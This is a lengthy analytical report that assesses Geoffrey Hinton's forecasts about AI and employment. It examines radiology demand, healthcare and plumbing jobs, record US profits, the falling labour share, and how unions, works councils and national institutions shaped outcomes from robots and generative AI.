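This growth fits Hinton's claim but is weak evidence for it. Healthcare was adding jobs long before chatbots, because the population was ageing and medicine could treat more illnesses. If AI had made staff much more productive and patients had responded by using much more care, the amount of care would be growing far faster than the number of workers. Employment figures alone can't distinguish this from hospitals hiring more people to work much as they did before.

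Healthcare jobs also depend on public money. The American tax law of 2025 that restored immediate deductions for equipment also cut future federal spending on Medicaid, the insurance programme for people with low incomes. Hospitals that lose income may hire fewer people, even if their patients want more care.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

Hinton has made a much more specific forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2016 he said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to be better at reading images within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Some later accounts exaggerate his forecast. The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026), a blog post by a software engineer, describes it as a prediction that radiology would cease to exist by 2021.

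Hinton was too early about the technology, but AI has moved in the direction he expected. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, writes that AI systems now help find abnormalities, measure tumours and put urgent scans first, and that some draft a preliminary interpretation. Hinton later told Newsnight that he was off by a factor of two, perhaps three, which would move the date from 2021 to between 2026 and 2031. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

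Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad. A decade later they are still in demand, according to Jones's commentary with Patrick O'Donnell, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (2026). Dans (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*, puts the increase in demand at 26% over the ten years and adds that nearly all radiologists use AI daily. "Demand" could mean posts, vacancies or scans, so the fact that it rose is more informative than the 26% figure. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has also said there are more radiologists than in 2016, according to OncoDaily's *Jensen Huang Delivers a Powerful, Hopeful Answer to Gloomy AI Job Forecasts*.

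Suppose a country had 1,000 radiologists, 30 of whom retired each year, and training took five years. If it had admitted no new trainees after 2016, those already in training would have kept the number steady until 2021. By 2026 there would have been only 850. If the country had then resumed training, the first new radiologists would have qualified in 2031. Continuing to train radiologists carried a smaller risk, since any whom AI made redundant would still have been qualified doctors.

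### Why radiologists still have jobs

Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors on which scan to order, discuss unclear results and carry out some procedures. The Observation Deck argues that Hinton went wrong because he did not ask what the job involved.

AI may not even make reading scans much faster. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can in some ways slow radiologists down, because someone must work out which detections are false. Suppose ten of 1,000 scans show a tumour, and AI finds nine of them but also flags 5% of the healthy scans. The radiologist must examine about 59 flagged scans, about 50 of which are false alarms. If she can't risk missing the tenth tumour, she must also read the other 941 scans.

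Huang has a more optimistic explanation. According to the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, he said AI lets radiologists handle more cases, which raises hospitals' income and leads them to want more radiologists. This can happen if patients are waiting for scans and the hospital is paid for each scan. If insurers reduce the fee as scans become cheaper to read, the hospital has less reason to hire.

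Some of the reported shortage is of radiologic technologists, a different job that involves positioning patients and operating the scanners. Jones says the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of them, roughly 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have. Employers there hired about one person for every four posts they advertised. Jones and O'Donnell run training schemes for such jobs, so they have an interest in the shortage, though the figures come from the labour-data firm Lightcast. The shortage is very weak evidence of how well AI can read images, since a technologist's work is largely physical. But it illustrates Hinton's point about elasticity, because every additional scan needs someone to carry it out.

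### Huang on Hinton's record

Critics now routinely use the radiology forecast to discredit Hinton's other warnings. In September 2026, Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein that "All of his predictions have been wrong", as Constantin reported. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) shows that Klein had asked about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe. Huang called the number "not grounded on science" and said of people who make such forecasts that "Their track record is horrible".

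In his reply to Huang in the Guardian, Hinton said that people wouldn't get on a bus if they knew it had a 10% chance of crashing. This is a fair defence of the estimate. A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 10% chance isn't wrong just because it hasn't happened. Hinton had told CNN in August that such estimates were a "wild guess".

Hinton's reply does not defend his radiology forecast, which was definite and had a date, or his prediction about unemployment, which neither man discussed in the reported exchange. But Huang's "all" is false, because Hinton backed neural networks when few researchers believed in them, and Nvidia now earns most of its money from chips that run them.

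The Observation Deck makes the better criticism that Hinton's forecasts go beyond his expertise. He was roughly right, though early, about what AI would learn to do in radiology, but wrong about how this would affect employment. In predicting mass unemployment, he again infers how many people employers will need from AI's abilities, this time for many occupations at once. That is a good reason to trust his views on jobs less than his views on AI.

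One failed forecast is a small sample, and Hinton was unlucky to choose radiology. Licensing, rising patient numbers and the danger of fatal mistakes protect radiologists' jobs but not those of call-centre workers. Hinton also seems to have changed his mind about healthcare since 2016. If people would use five times as much of it when doctors became more efficient, a country introducing AI would have no reason to stop training radiologists.

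### When AI is better than the doctor

Hinton's healthcare example assumes that AI helps doctors. If AI can treat patients without them, people may get five times as much healthcare with fewer doctors. Microsoft released some evidence for this possibility in June 2025, the same month he gave the example.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) compared Microsoft's AI system, MAI-DxO, with practising physicians on hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Both worked through simulated versions of the cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The AI diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly, and the physicians about 20%.

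The physicians had to work without outside resources such as reference books, so the comparison exaggerates the AI's lead. A generalist would normally send a very hard case to a specialist, so a score of 20% is weak evidence of how physicians perform in ordinary practice. Real patients may be confused, frightened or unconscious, and unable to answer the AI's questions as clearly as a simulation does. Someone also has to examine the patient, explain the choices and carry out the treatment.

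The time a doctor spends on those other tasks determines how far growing demand can protect the job. Suppose an appointment takes 20 minutes, 12 of them for diagnosis. If AI takes over the diagnosis, the doctor needs eight minutes, and patients would have to make 2.5 times as many appointments to keep every doctor employed. If AI later leaves the doctor only two minutes of work, they would have to make ten times the original number. Once AI can handle the whole appointment, no increase in demand can protect the doctor's job.

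Hospitals might still employ doctors to check AI's work, but this is worthwhile only if doctors correct more errors than they introduce. If AI gets 85 of 100 cases right, a doctor who corrects 12 errors and wrongly overrules two right answers raises the total to 95, while a doctor who corrects five errors and overrules ten right answers lowers it to 80. Patients would be better off without the second doctor's check, and hospitals would pay for it only if the law required it or patients wanted it.

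Wu points out that people can't safely hand a task to a machine unless they understand the task well enough to recognise the machine's mistakes. Doctors learn this by reading many scans or seeing many patients themselves. If trainees rely on AI from the start, they may never become good enough to add anything to it.

### Administrators, nurses and aides

Two different things can protect a healthcare job. People may want much more of the work when it gets cheaper, or AI may be unable to do it. A doctor's job currently has some of both. The table applies the two tests to other jobs, based on what the work consists of:

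| Job | How much AI can do | Extra demand when the work gets cheaper | What could reduce employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Much of it | Very little | AI that handles letters, bookings and claims |
| Nurse | Records and some advice | Considerable while patients are waiting | Tight budgets; AI that frees time for more patients |
| Care aide | Very little | Considerable, if someone pays | Tight budgets; capable robots |
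| Plumber | Very little | Little | Less building work; capable robots |

Administrators have the least protection. Patients don't want five times as many bills or appointment letters, so the work resembles the niece's more than the doctor's. Hospitals could spend the savings on care, and healthcare employment might even grow while administrative jobs disappeared. That would help an administrator only if she could move into one of the new jobs, and nursing takes years of training.

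Nurses do both paperwork and physical care. If records take up a third of a nurse's shift and AI does all of them, a hospital can give each nurse 50% more patients or let nurses spend longer with the patients they have. Some laws limit the first option. California, for example, sets a minimum ratio of nurses to patients, so hospitals there can't respond to every gain in efficiency by cutting nurses.

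People may also prefer human care. Burleigh quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, as saying "You wouldn't want a robot nurse" because nursing involves human empathy. That is probably true for patients who can choose between the two, but a patient who would otherwise wait all night for help might accept a robot.

Care aides, who help people wash, dress and eat, are probably the safest of these workers from today's AI. Burleigh cites a 2024 McKinsey report that listed care at home among the tasks AI could not perform. But even if the jobs survive, their already low pay could fall further, because the work requires less training than nursing and displaced office workers could compete for it fairly quickly.

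### Plumbers

Hinton recommends plumbing for a different reason from healthcare. He expects AI to take "a long time" to match people at physical work. Plumbers work in cramped, unfamiliar places, and no two jobs are quite alike. AI can help diagnose a leak or write the bill, but a person still has to do the repair.

But households don't want five times as many repairs, so plumbers lack the protection that Hinton attributes to doctors. If robots made plumbers five times as productive and the elasticity were 0.2, 72% of the jobs would go. Doctors could lose their jobs as AI gets better at medicine, while plumbers could lose theirs to better robots. Hinton gave no date for those robots beyond "a long time".

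Building work also depends on the economy. Wolf Street reports that construction employed 8.37 million Americans in November, 93,000 more than a year earlier, helped by the boom in AI data centres and with electricians reportedly scarce. A fall in AI investment would end some of those jobs. Construction also shrank badly between 2007 and 2011 because house building collapsed, not because robots replaced workers.

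Healthcare and physical work probably won't provide enough jobs for office workers if AI displaces them quickly. Mass unemployment would mean about 10 million more unemployed Americans. Healthcare, social assistance and construction together added about 563,000 jobs in the past year. At that rate, they would take almost 18 years to employ 10 million people, even if none of the jobs went to people leaving school. They could grow faster if wages fell or governments spent more, but the new workers would need training.

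Mass unemployment in other industries would also affect healthcare jobs. American healthcare kept adding jobs through the recession of 2008–09, which shows that it can withstand a bad downturn. But workers pay for much of it through taxes and insurance premiums, and many Americans get their insurance from an employer. If millions of them lost their jobs for good, they would need as much care as before, but hospitals would have less money to hire staff.

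## Who is receiving the gains from AI

Besides unemployment, Hinton predicted "a huge rise in profits" and said that AI would make a few people much richer and most people poorer. By late 2026 American profits and the largest American fortunes had reached record levels, while the average worker's pay had barely changed after inflation. Whether AI was responsible is much less clear, because companies that have little to do with AI also did well, and workers' share of income began falling long before ChatGPT.

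### Record profits

American companies earned profits at an annual rate of $4.42 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). GDP grew by 6% over the same period, before adjusting for inflation, so profits rose from 11.5% to 13.4% of GDP. Over two-thirds of the increase in profits came in the second and third quarters, when they rose by $384 billion and $206 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

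That is a huge rise by most standards, but it continues a long one. The economist Dean Baker calculates that profits after tax grew from 5.8% of GDP in 2000 to 10.7% in late 2024 and 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, also gives the growth by industry since the year before the pandemic:

| Industry | Rise in profits, 2019 to second quarter of 2026 |
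|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 590% |
| Computers and electronic products | 303% |
| Chemicals (largely drugs) | 292% |
| Information | 270% |
| Retail | 111% |
| Food processing | 48% |
| GDP, for comparison | 54% |

AI sales probably explain part of the rise in profits in computers and electronics, which include chips, and in information, which includes software. They can't explain why oil companies did better than either, or why shops doubled their profits. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, gave EconoTimes a list of reasons that does not include AI: weaker unions, dominant companies, tariffs, lower corporate taxes and lower interest costs.

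### Who makes money from selling AI

So far, the companies that supply computing power have gained far more than the companies that develop AI models. Nvidia reported a net profit of $31.9 billion on revenue of $57 billion for the quarter ending in October 2025, a margin of 56%. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, also earn good margins. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $39.8 billion on sales of $107.6 billion in 2024, a margin of 37%, though much of its work has nothing to do with AI.

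OpenAI spends more than twice what it earns. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), citing figures in the Wall Street Journal, reports that its revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026 to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. It therefore lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it would bring the loss to $13.5 billion. Anthropic has not yet made a net profit either.

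OpenAI's costs are partly other companies' revenue. Investors give money to OpenAI, OpenAI pays cloud companies for computing, and the cloud companies buy chips from Nvidia. Some of the money also leaves the country. According to *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), American net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, were running at $450 billion a year by the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023.

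Hinton expects AI companies to earn back their investments by selling employers a replacement for workers. Chip makers, however, can earn a great deal while those investments are still losing money. If employers never save enough on wages to pay for the investments, investors will stop spending and chip makers' profits will fall.

Nvidia's growth gives a rough idea of how much the equipment boom has added to American profits. Its revenue for the quarter it reported in May 2026 was 85% higher than a year earlier, an increase of about $150 billion at an annual rate. If Nvidia kept 56 cents of each extra dollar as profit, its annualized profit grew by about $84 billion. That is about a tenth of the $830 billion rise in total American profits, although the two figures cover slightly different periods.

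Hinton also expected the companies that use AI to gain. There is little sign of this yet in the national figures. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely came before AI. He credits ordinary automation, tighter control of costs and investment in equipment. He thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated the gains in fewer companies.

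### The fall in workers' share

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. (Gross domestic income measures the same economy as GDP by adding up what everyone earns.) Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The share was 49.5% in 1929, the first year in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' official annual series, *Shares of gross domestic income*, so 2026 may not set a record low.

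| Year | Employees' pay and benefits, share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5% |
| 1970 (highest) | 58.4% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2025 | 50.9% |
| 2026, third quarter | 49.6% |

The labor share has fallen by 7 percentage points since 2000, but 4.9 of those points came before 2023, so generative AI can't have caused them. The recent fall has been faster, with a drop of 1.3 points since 2025, but the share also fell quickly between 2020 and 2022, by 2.9 points. That earlier drop was partly because the pandemic had pushed the share up by reducing profits more than pay.

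Economists at the New York Fed found very little unusual about the decline in the labour share since the pandemic (*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, 2026, on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics). The labour share usually rises in a recession and falls during the recovery, and it did so again. Almost none of the decline came from the economy shifting from industries that spend most of their income on staff, such as healthcare, to industries that rely more on machines. Such a shift would lower the national share even if no industry changed how it divided its income. The payroll share, which leaves out benefits, fell within industries between 2019 and 2024, as it had in 1999–2004 and 2007–2012.

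Their post gives technology, the growth of a few very successful "superstar" firms, and higher markups (prices further above cost) as possible reasons for the long decline. Its industry data end in 2024, so it offers little evidence on whether AI contributed to the latest drop.

### Self-employment, tax and depreciation

Part of the long decline in employees' share comes from how statisticians classify income. If an electrician on a $60,000 salary starts working for himself and earns the same amount, employees' share falls because the bureau counts his earnings as a business owner's income.

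The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the labor share, which covers businesses outside farming, includes an estimate for the work of self-employed people. It has fallen even further, from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Leaving out the self-employed is therefore not the main reason for the fall.

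Tax matters more. In the United States, the profits of many smaller companies, known as pass-throughs, go straight onto the owners' personal tax returns. A dentist who owns her practice might take $100,000 as salary and $150,000 as profit, although she earned all of it by treating patients. Tax changes since 1986 have encouraged more owners to do this. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, estimate that this shift accounts for a third of the fall in the labour share of American corporations between 1978 and 2017. The Becker Friedman Institute puts the measured fall at 5 points, which would make the real fall about 3.4 points.

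Depreciation, the value that buildings and equipment lose as they age, also makes workers' share look smaller. Gross domestic income includes it, but nobody can spend it without letting the equipment run down. Suppose a country earns 100, pays workers 52 and loses 15 to depreciation. Workers receive 52% of gross income and 61% of net income, which is what remains after depreciation. If depreciation rises to 18 and pay falls to 50, workers' share of gross income drops by two points, but their share of net income is still 61%. AI servers wear out or become obsolete quickly, so the gap between the two shares widens as companies spend more on them.

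The economist Scott Sumner cites depreciation and sales taxes to argue that owners have gained considerably less than workers have lost. His comment appears in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* alongside a repost of Tabarrok (2026). Sumner adds that much of the growth in capital income is the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which most people don't think of as profit.

This is a good objection to treating the whole decline since 2000 as a transfer to shareholders. It is weaker for the past year, when profits rose by 1.9% of GDP while employees' share of income fell by about 1.3 points. The comparison is rough because the profit figure probably includes American companies' foreign earnings, but depreciation was clearly not the only thing that grew.

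### How much AI has contributed

Nobody has yet measured generative AI's effect on the American labour share, but the job cuts that employers blame on AI are far too few to explain the recent drop. Employers had announced 142,393 of these cuts up to November. Even if each job had cost $100,000 a year in pay and benefits, the total would be about $14 billion. The drop of 1.3 points since 2025 is worth about $430 billion a year, 30 times as much.

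AI could also have reduced pay by making employers less willing to hire or give raises. But unfilled jobs at $100,000 each would account for the full $430 billion only if there were 4.3 million of them, and there is no sign of a loss that large in the employment figures. AI may also have lowered workers' share of total income by increasing Nvidia's earnings, since total income then grows even if every worker earns the same as before.

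Comparing places with more and less AI is a better way to isolate its effect. *AI Innovation and the Labor Share in European Regions*, a 2025 paper by Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini, does this with data going back to 2000. It found that the labour share fell by 0.5% to 1.6% for every doubling of a region's AI innovation, or 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on a labour share of 52%. This supports Hinton's expectation that owners will gain more than workers. But the study mostly covers older kinds of AI, and the regions that invent AI are not always the ones where employers use it.

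### When a smaller share means lower pay

Workers can receive a smaller share of income and still earn more, if total income grows enough. Suppose the labour share starts at *s*, falls by *d*, and total income grows by *g* after inflation. Workers' total pay changes by this factor:

pay after ÷ pay before = (*s* − *d*) × (1 + *g*) ÷ *s*

Pay stays the same when:

*g* = *d* ÷ (*s* − *d*)

The table starts with a total income of 1,000. The labour share then falls by two percentage points while total income grows by 4%.

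| Starting labour share | Pay before | Pay after | Growth needed to keep pay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 603.2 | 3.4% |
| 52% | 520 | 520 | 4.0% |
| 50% | 500 | 499.2 | 4.2% |

Workers gain slightly if their share of income starts at 60%, while owners' income rises from 400 to 436.8. Workers gain nothing if their share starts at 52%, and they lose if it starts lower. If the number of workers also grows, total income has to grow even faster to keep each worker's pay the same.

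The United States is close to this break-even point. The share of total income going to pay fell from 50.9% in 2025 to 49.6%, so total income had to grow by 2.6% for total pay to hold steady. Real gross domestic income grew at annual rates of 2.3% in the second quarter and 4.4% in the third, so total pay has probably changed little.

Figures for hourly pay are similar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that hourly compensation rose 0.7% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose 2.4% (revised up from 2.1%). But average hourly earnings rose less than prices in the year to November. The two pay measures cover different months, and compensation includes benefits and bonuses that hourly earnings leave out.

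In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein explains how slow pay growth lowers the labour share:

change in labour share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity

With the bureau's figures, the formula gives 0.7 − 2.4, a fall of 1.7% in workers' share, or about 0.9 percentage points on a share of 54%. This is approximate because the bureau adjusts pay for consumer prices, which can rise faster than the prices companies receive. Workers' pay grew a little, but most of the gain from higher productivity went elsewhere. Bernstein shows a similar pattern over a longer period, quoting the journalist Greg Ip's calculation that real hourly wages had risen 3% since the end of 2019, while real profits had risen 50%.

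The economist Alex Tabarrok says that total pay, adjusted for inflation, is higher than ever. He adds that labour's share peaked during the recessions of 2008 and 2020, when few workers would have said they were doing well. Tabarrok is right that a falling share does not by itself make anyone poorer, and on these figures Hinton's prediction that AI will make "most people poorer" has not come true.

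However, average pay can rise even when most people become poorer. Suppose nine people earn $50,000 each and a tenth earns $550,000. If the nine lose 2% and the tenth gains 10%, average pay rises by 4.6%, although nine of the ten earn less. A proper test of Hinton's claim would have to track the pay of middle and low earners, and of people who have lost jobs to AI.

### The richest Americans and everyone else

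The best-supported part of Hinton's forecast is that AI will make "a few people much richer." About 20 Americans now own wealth equal to 12% of the country's annual output, or roughly $200 billion each. At the height of the Gilded Age, in the late nineteenth century, the equivalent group owned wealth equal to about 3%. These figures are based on data from the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman and appear in an article reposted by NJFAC as *Falling wages, surging wealth* (2026), which notes that other economists' methods give somewhat different numbers.

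Much of this wealth is in shares, whose prices depend on what investors expect companies to earn. People can therefore become very rich from AI before it makes a profit, as OpenAI's owners may when the company sells shares to the public. They can also lose much of that wealth if investors lower their expectations.

Few households own enough shares to benefit much if AI raises share prices. As Trammell and Patel noted, the richest 1% of Americans held 54% of households' shares in public companies in 2023, and the poorer half held 1%. If AI made those shares worth another $1 trillion, the average gain would be about $400,000 per household in the top 1% and about $150 per household in the poorer half, assuming there are about 135 million households.

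Long (2026), writing for ITIF in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, argues that shareholders have received less than the rise in profits implies. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68% and profits after tax by 113%, but dividends and interest grew by only 52%. Companies kept most of the extra profit, and the amount they retained rose by 168%. Long considers this good for the country because companies can use the money for investment and research that make them more productive and competitive.

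That may happen, but retained profits still belong to the shareholders. If a company keeps $1 billion and uses it well, its shares should rise in value by at least $1 billion in total, and shareholders can sell some when they want cash. Workers benefit only if the investment raises pay or lowers prices, and an investment in AI that replaces them might do neither.

### Free and cheap AI services

Income figures also leave out what people gain from using AI. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a medical bill may save an hour or a fee, but nobody's income rises. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what a service is worth to people and what they pay for it.

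Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated how much users gain from generative AI by asking Americans how much money they would want for giving it up for a month. The average was $98. In the Wall Street Journal in August 2025, they multiplied this by 12 months and 82 million adult users to get about $97 billion for 2024. AI companies' revenue from these services was a small fraction of that, so users received most of the value, which is consistent with Nordhaus's estimate for earlier inventions.

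The total is probably larger now that more people use better models, but it is uncertain because people find it hard to price something they get for free. The benefit comes to less than $1,200 a year per user. That is useful to someone who keeps her job, but it is only about 3% of the pay of a clerk who loses a $40,000 salary, and it isn't cash she can spend on rent. Investors also fund some of the benefit by covering OpenAI's losses. If the company has to raise prices or show more advertisements to become profitable, users will keep less of the benefit.

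## Whether different institutions lead to different outcomes

If Hinton is right that capitalism rather than AI causes the harm, the same technology should hurt workers less in places with different rules. Economists can test this by comparing what happened to workers in places that adopted similar machines under different labour laws. The comparison is always imperfect because such places also differ in what they produce and who buys it.

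Almost every country using robots or AI on a large scale, including the United States, Germany and Norway, has private companies competing for profit. China's government steers its economy much more, but most Chinese companies are trying to make money too. Comparing these countries can show whether unions, labour law or retraining protect workers, but not how workers would fare without capitalism.

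### Robots in the United States and Germany

The best-studied case is the industrial robot, a programmable machine that can weld, paint or assemble without an operator. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated how robots affected local employment and wages in the United States. According to Brown, they used data on 19 industries and 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They calculated how exposed each area was to robots:

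exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

If carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers and other industries add none, a town where a tenth of the workforce makes cars has an exposure of two robots per thousand workers. An American industry might buy robots because it is already in trouble, which would make robots look more harmful than they are. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore relied on how quickly the same industries adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in using them.

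Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied almost the same method to Germany and got a very different result.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1990–2007 | 1994–2014 |
| Robots added per thousand workers | About 1 | About 4.6 |
| Local jobs per extra robot | About 6 fewer | No clear change (estimate: 0.3 more) |
| Local wages, per extra robot per thousand workers | 0.77% lower | No clear change (estimate: 0.04% lower) |
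| Jobs outside manufacturing | Fewer in construction, shops and personal services | About 2 more per robot, mostly in services to businesses |

The American loss of six jobs per robot includes jobs in shops and other local businesses that lost customers. Acemoglu and Restrepo put the loss for the country as a whole lower, at 3.3 jobs per robot, because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods and higher profits.

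In Germany, each robot removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, and new service jobs made up for them. These estimates are imprecise. Dauth and colleagues calculate the margin of error in two ways, and the wider one allows for a net loss of up to four jobs per robot, which is still smaller than the local estimate of six for the United States.

German factories mostly kept the workers they had and hired fewer new ones. Just over half of the loss in manufacturing jobs fell on people who had not yet started work in 1994. Many young people began their careers in services instead, and more of them went to university. Workers already in the factories became more likely to stay with their employer, usually in a different occupation.

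Average earnings hardly changed, but workers who stayed at their factory earned more and those who had to leave earned less. Over twenty years, machine operators in industries that added many robots lost about 41% of one year's pay, compared with those in industries that added few.

### Why the difference may not come from institutions

Strong employee representation and high dismissal costs give German employers a reason to retrain staff. To see whether this mattered, Dauth and colleagues compared areas with high and low union membership. Robots removed about three times as many manufacturing jobs where membership was low. This fits the idea that institutions affect job losses, but the two estimates are so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance. Areas with strong unions may also differ in other ways, as Dauth and colleagues acknowledge.

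Exports are another plausible explanation. Robots displaced factory workers at similar rates in the car industry and in other industries, but only the car industry's robots came with large gains in service jobs. Germany sells cars all over the world, and a carmaker that cuts its costs can sell more abroad, then spend more on local computing, cleaning and security firms. Foreign customers may therefore have protected German employment as much as German labour law did. Other countries can't all copy this, because one country's exports are another's imports.

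German carmakers also have powerful unions, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The difference in periods probably matters less, since Dauth and colleagues still found no net loss when they ended their data in 2007.

### Works councils

A comparison within one country avoids some of these problems. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) compares German workplaces with and without a works council, a committee that employees elect to represent them. A works council can veto a dismissal unless a labour court overrules it. Employees may elect one at any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but many don't, and only about 40% of German workers have one.

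The study follows workers at plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. It matches each with a similar worker at a plant without robots, in the same industry and occupation and with the same works council status. This gives one estimate of the effect of robots at plants with a council and another at plants without:

effect of the works council = effect of robots with a council − effect of robots without one

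Robots made production workers about four percentage points more likely to stay with their employer, but only in plants with a works council. Older workers benefited most. Works councils also prevented pay cuts for older workers and those doing routine manual tasks, whose wages were about 3.5% higher as a result.

The councils did not stop companies from buying robots. Plants with councils bought better robots, and their productivity grew more afterwards. Their share of workers in training was normally about five percentage points higher than at other plants, and about 15 points higher while they were introducing the robots. In ZEW's *Technologisation*, Schlenker attributes the productivity gains to this training and to councils making sure that the robots suited the plant.

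These results are better evidence that institutions matter than the comparison with the United States, but works councils were not assigned at random. Works councils represent 89% of workers at plants with more than 500 employees and only 9% at plants with five to 50. Findeisen and colleagues adjust for size and many other differences, but they may not account for better management. The extra job security also disappeared where replacement workers were hard to find, because employers there already had reasons to keep their workers.

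The effect of four percentage points is also small compared with the mass unemployment Hinton predicts. Of 100 production workers at a plant installing robots, about four stay who would have left without a works council. Employers could keep them because the plant had other work for them to do, and if AI could do that work too, there would be no jobs to retrain them for.

### Generative AI in the Nordic countries

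Norway, Sweden and Denmark have strong unions and widespread collective bargaining. If such institutions protect people from AI, young workers there should be doing better than young Americans.

Norway is a useful case because its workers use generative AI more than any others in Europe. AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* reports that 35% of them used it in 2025, compared with an EU average of 15%. The economists Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono used records of all Norwegian employees up to March 2025 to compare jobs with high and low exposure to AI. They found a slight decline for 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs, but it was too small to distinguish from chance.

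Results are worse in Sweden, where Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Storm, Different Boats* that young people's employment in exposed jobs fell 5.5%. They write in ProMarket that they followed every Swedish employer's payroll month by month, and that the gap between young and older workers is growing faster. Lodefalk says in AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* that AI mainly affects who gets the jobs, not how many there are. In Denmark, encouraging staff to use chatbots made no measurable difference to young people's employment.

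The Swedish decline is less than half the 13% that the Stanford economists first reported for young Americans. That may be because Swedish institutions work better, but the Swedish records cover the whole workforce, while the American figure comes from one payroll company's records and may overstate the national decline. So it is not yet clear that young Americans have done worse.

Job protection can also hurt people starting their careers. *Youth employment and temporary contracts in Europe* (2026) finds that young people are more often confined to temporary jobs in countries with stricter employment protection. An employer who can't easily dismiss permanent staff may respond to AI by not hiring any more of them. German factories adjusted to robots in a similar way, and Swedish employers may be doing the same now.

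Direct evidence on works councils and AI will take longer. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project, which runs until September 2028, describes the subject as largely unstudied. German works councils already have legal rights over many uses of AI, and Covington's *German co-determination framework for employers (As of July 2026)* (2026) advises companies to check early whether they must involve the council. Since 2021, councils that have to assess an AI system have also had the right to call in an outside expert at the employer's expense.

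### Hollywood's contracts

American screenwriters won some of the best-known limits on AI in 2023, after a 148-day strike. Under their contract, a studio can't credit AI as a writer or require a writer to use it, and must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI. According to Rutgers, the contract also set minimum numbers of writers for television shows.

The minimum numbers of writers probably protect jobs more than the rules on AI do. If a series must have five writers, the studio can't save money by replacing three of them with a chatbot. But the contract doesn't require studios to make a particular number of series. The writers' union, the Writers Guild of America, says in its summary of the next contract that there are fewer jobs because the industry has shrunk, and doesn't blame AI for this (WGA).

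That next contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. It keeps the 2023 protections and requires companies to notify the union if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems. The union can then ask for talks about the licence, including payment, but the summary mentions no guarantee that writers will be paid. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary fairly light on AI.

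Actors negotiated a more direct limit on replacement. The University of Georgia's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that producers may use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital double. The union expects this to restrict AI performers to a few unusual cases, but the limit could be much weaker if arbitrators accept a lower cost as additional value.

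These contracts show that workers can win limits on AI under capitalism, at least when they can stop production. Few American workers can, since only about 6% of those in the private sector belong to a union. Paralegals and call-centre workers, whom Hinton thinks AI will replace soon, would find it much harder to win such limits.

### Dismissals in China

China's leaders are urging companies to adopt AI, while its courts have made it more expensive to dismiss people because of it. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract on several grounds, including a "major change in the objective circumstances". The main legal question is whether AI counts as such a change, and courts and arbitration panels in several cities have decided that it doesn't.

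In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published the case of a man who had collected map data by hand since 2009. His employer switched to automated collection in 2024 and dismissed him, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Arbitrators ruled in his favour.

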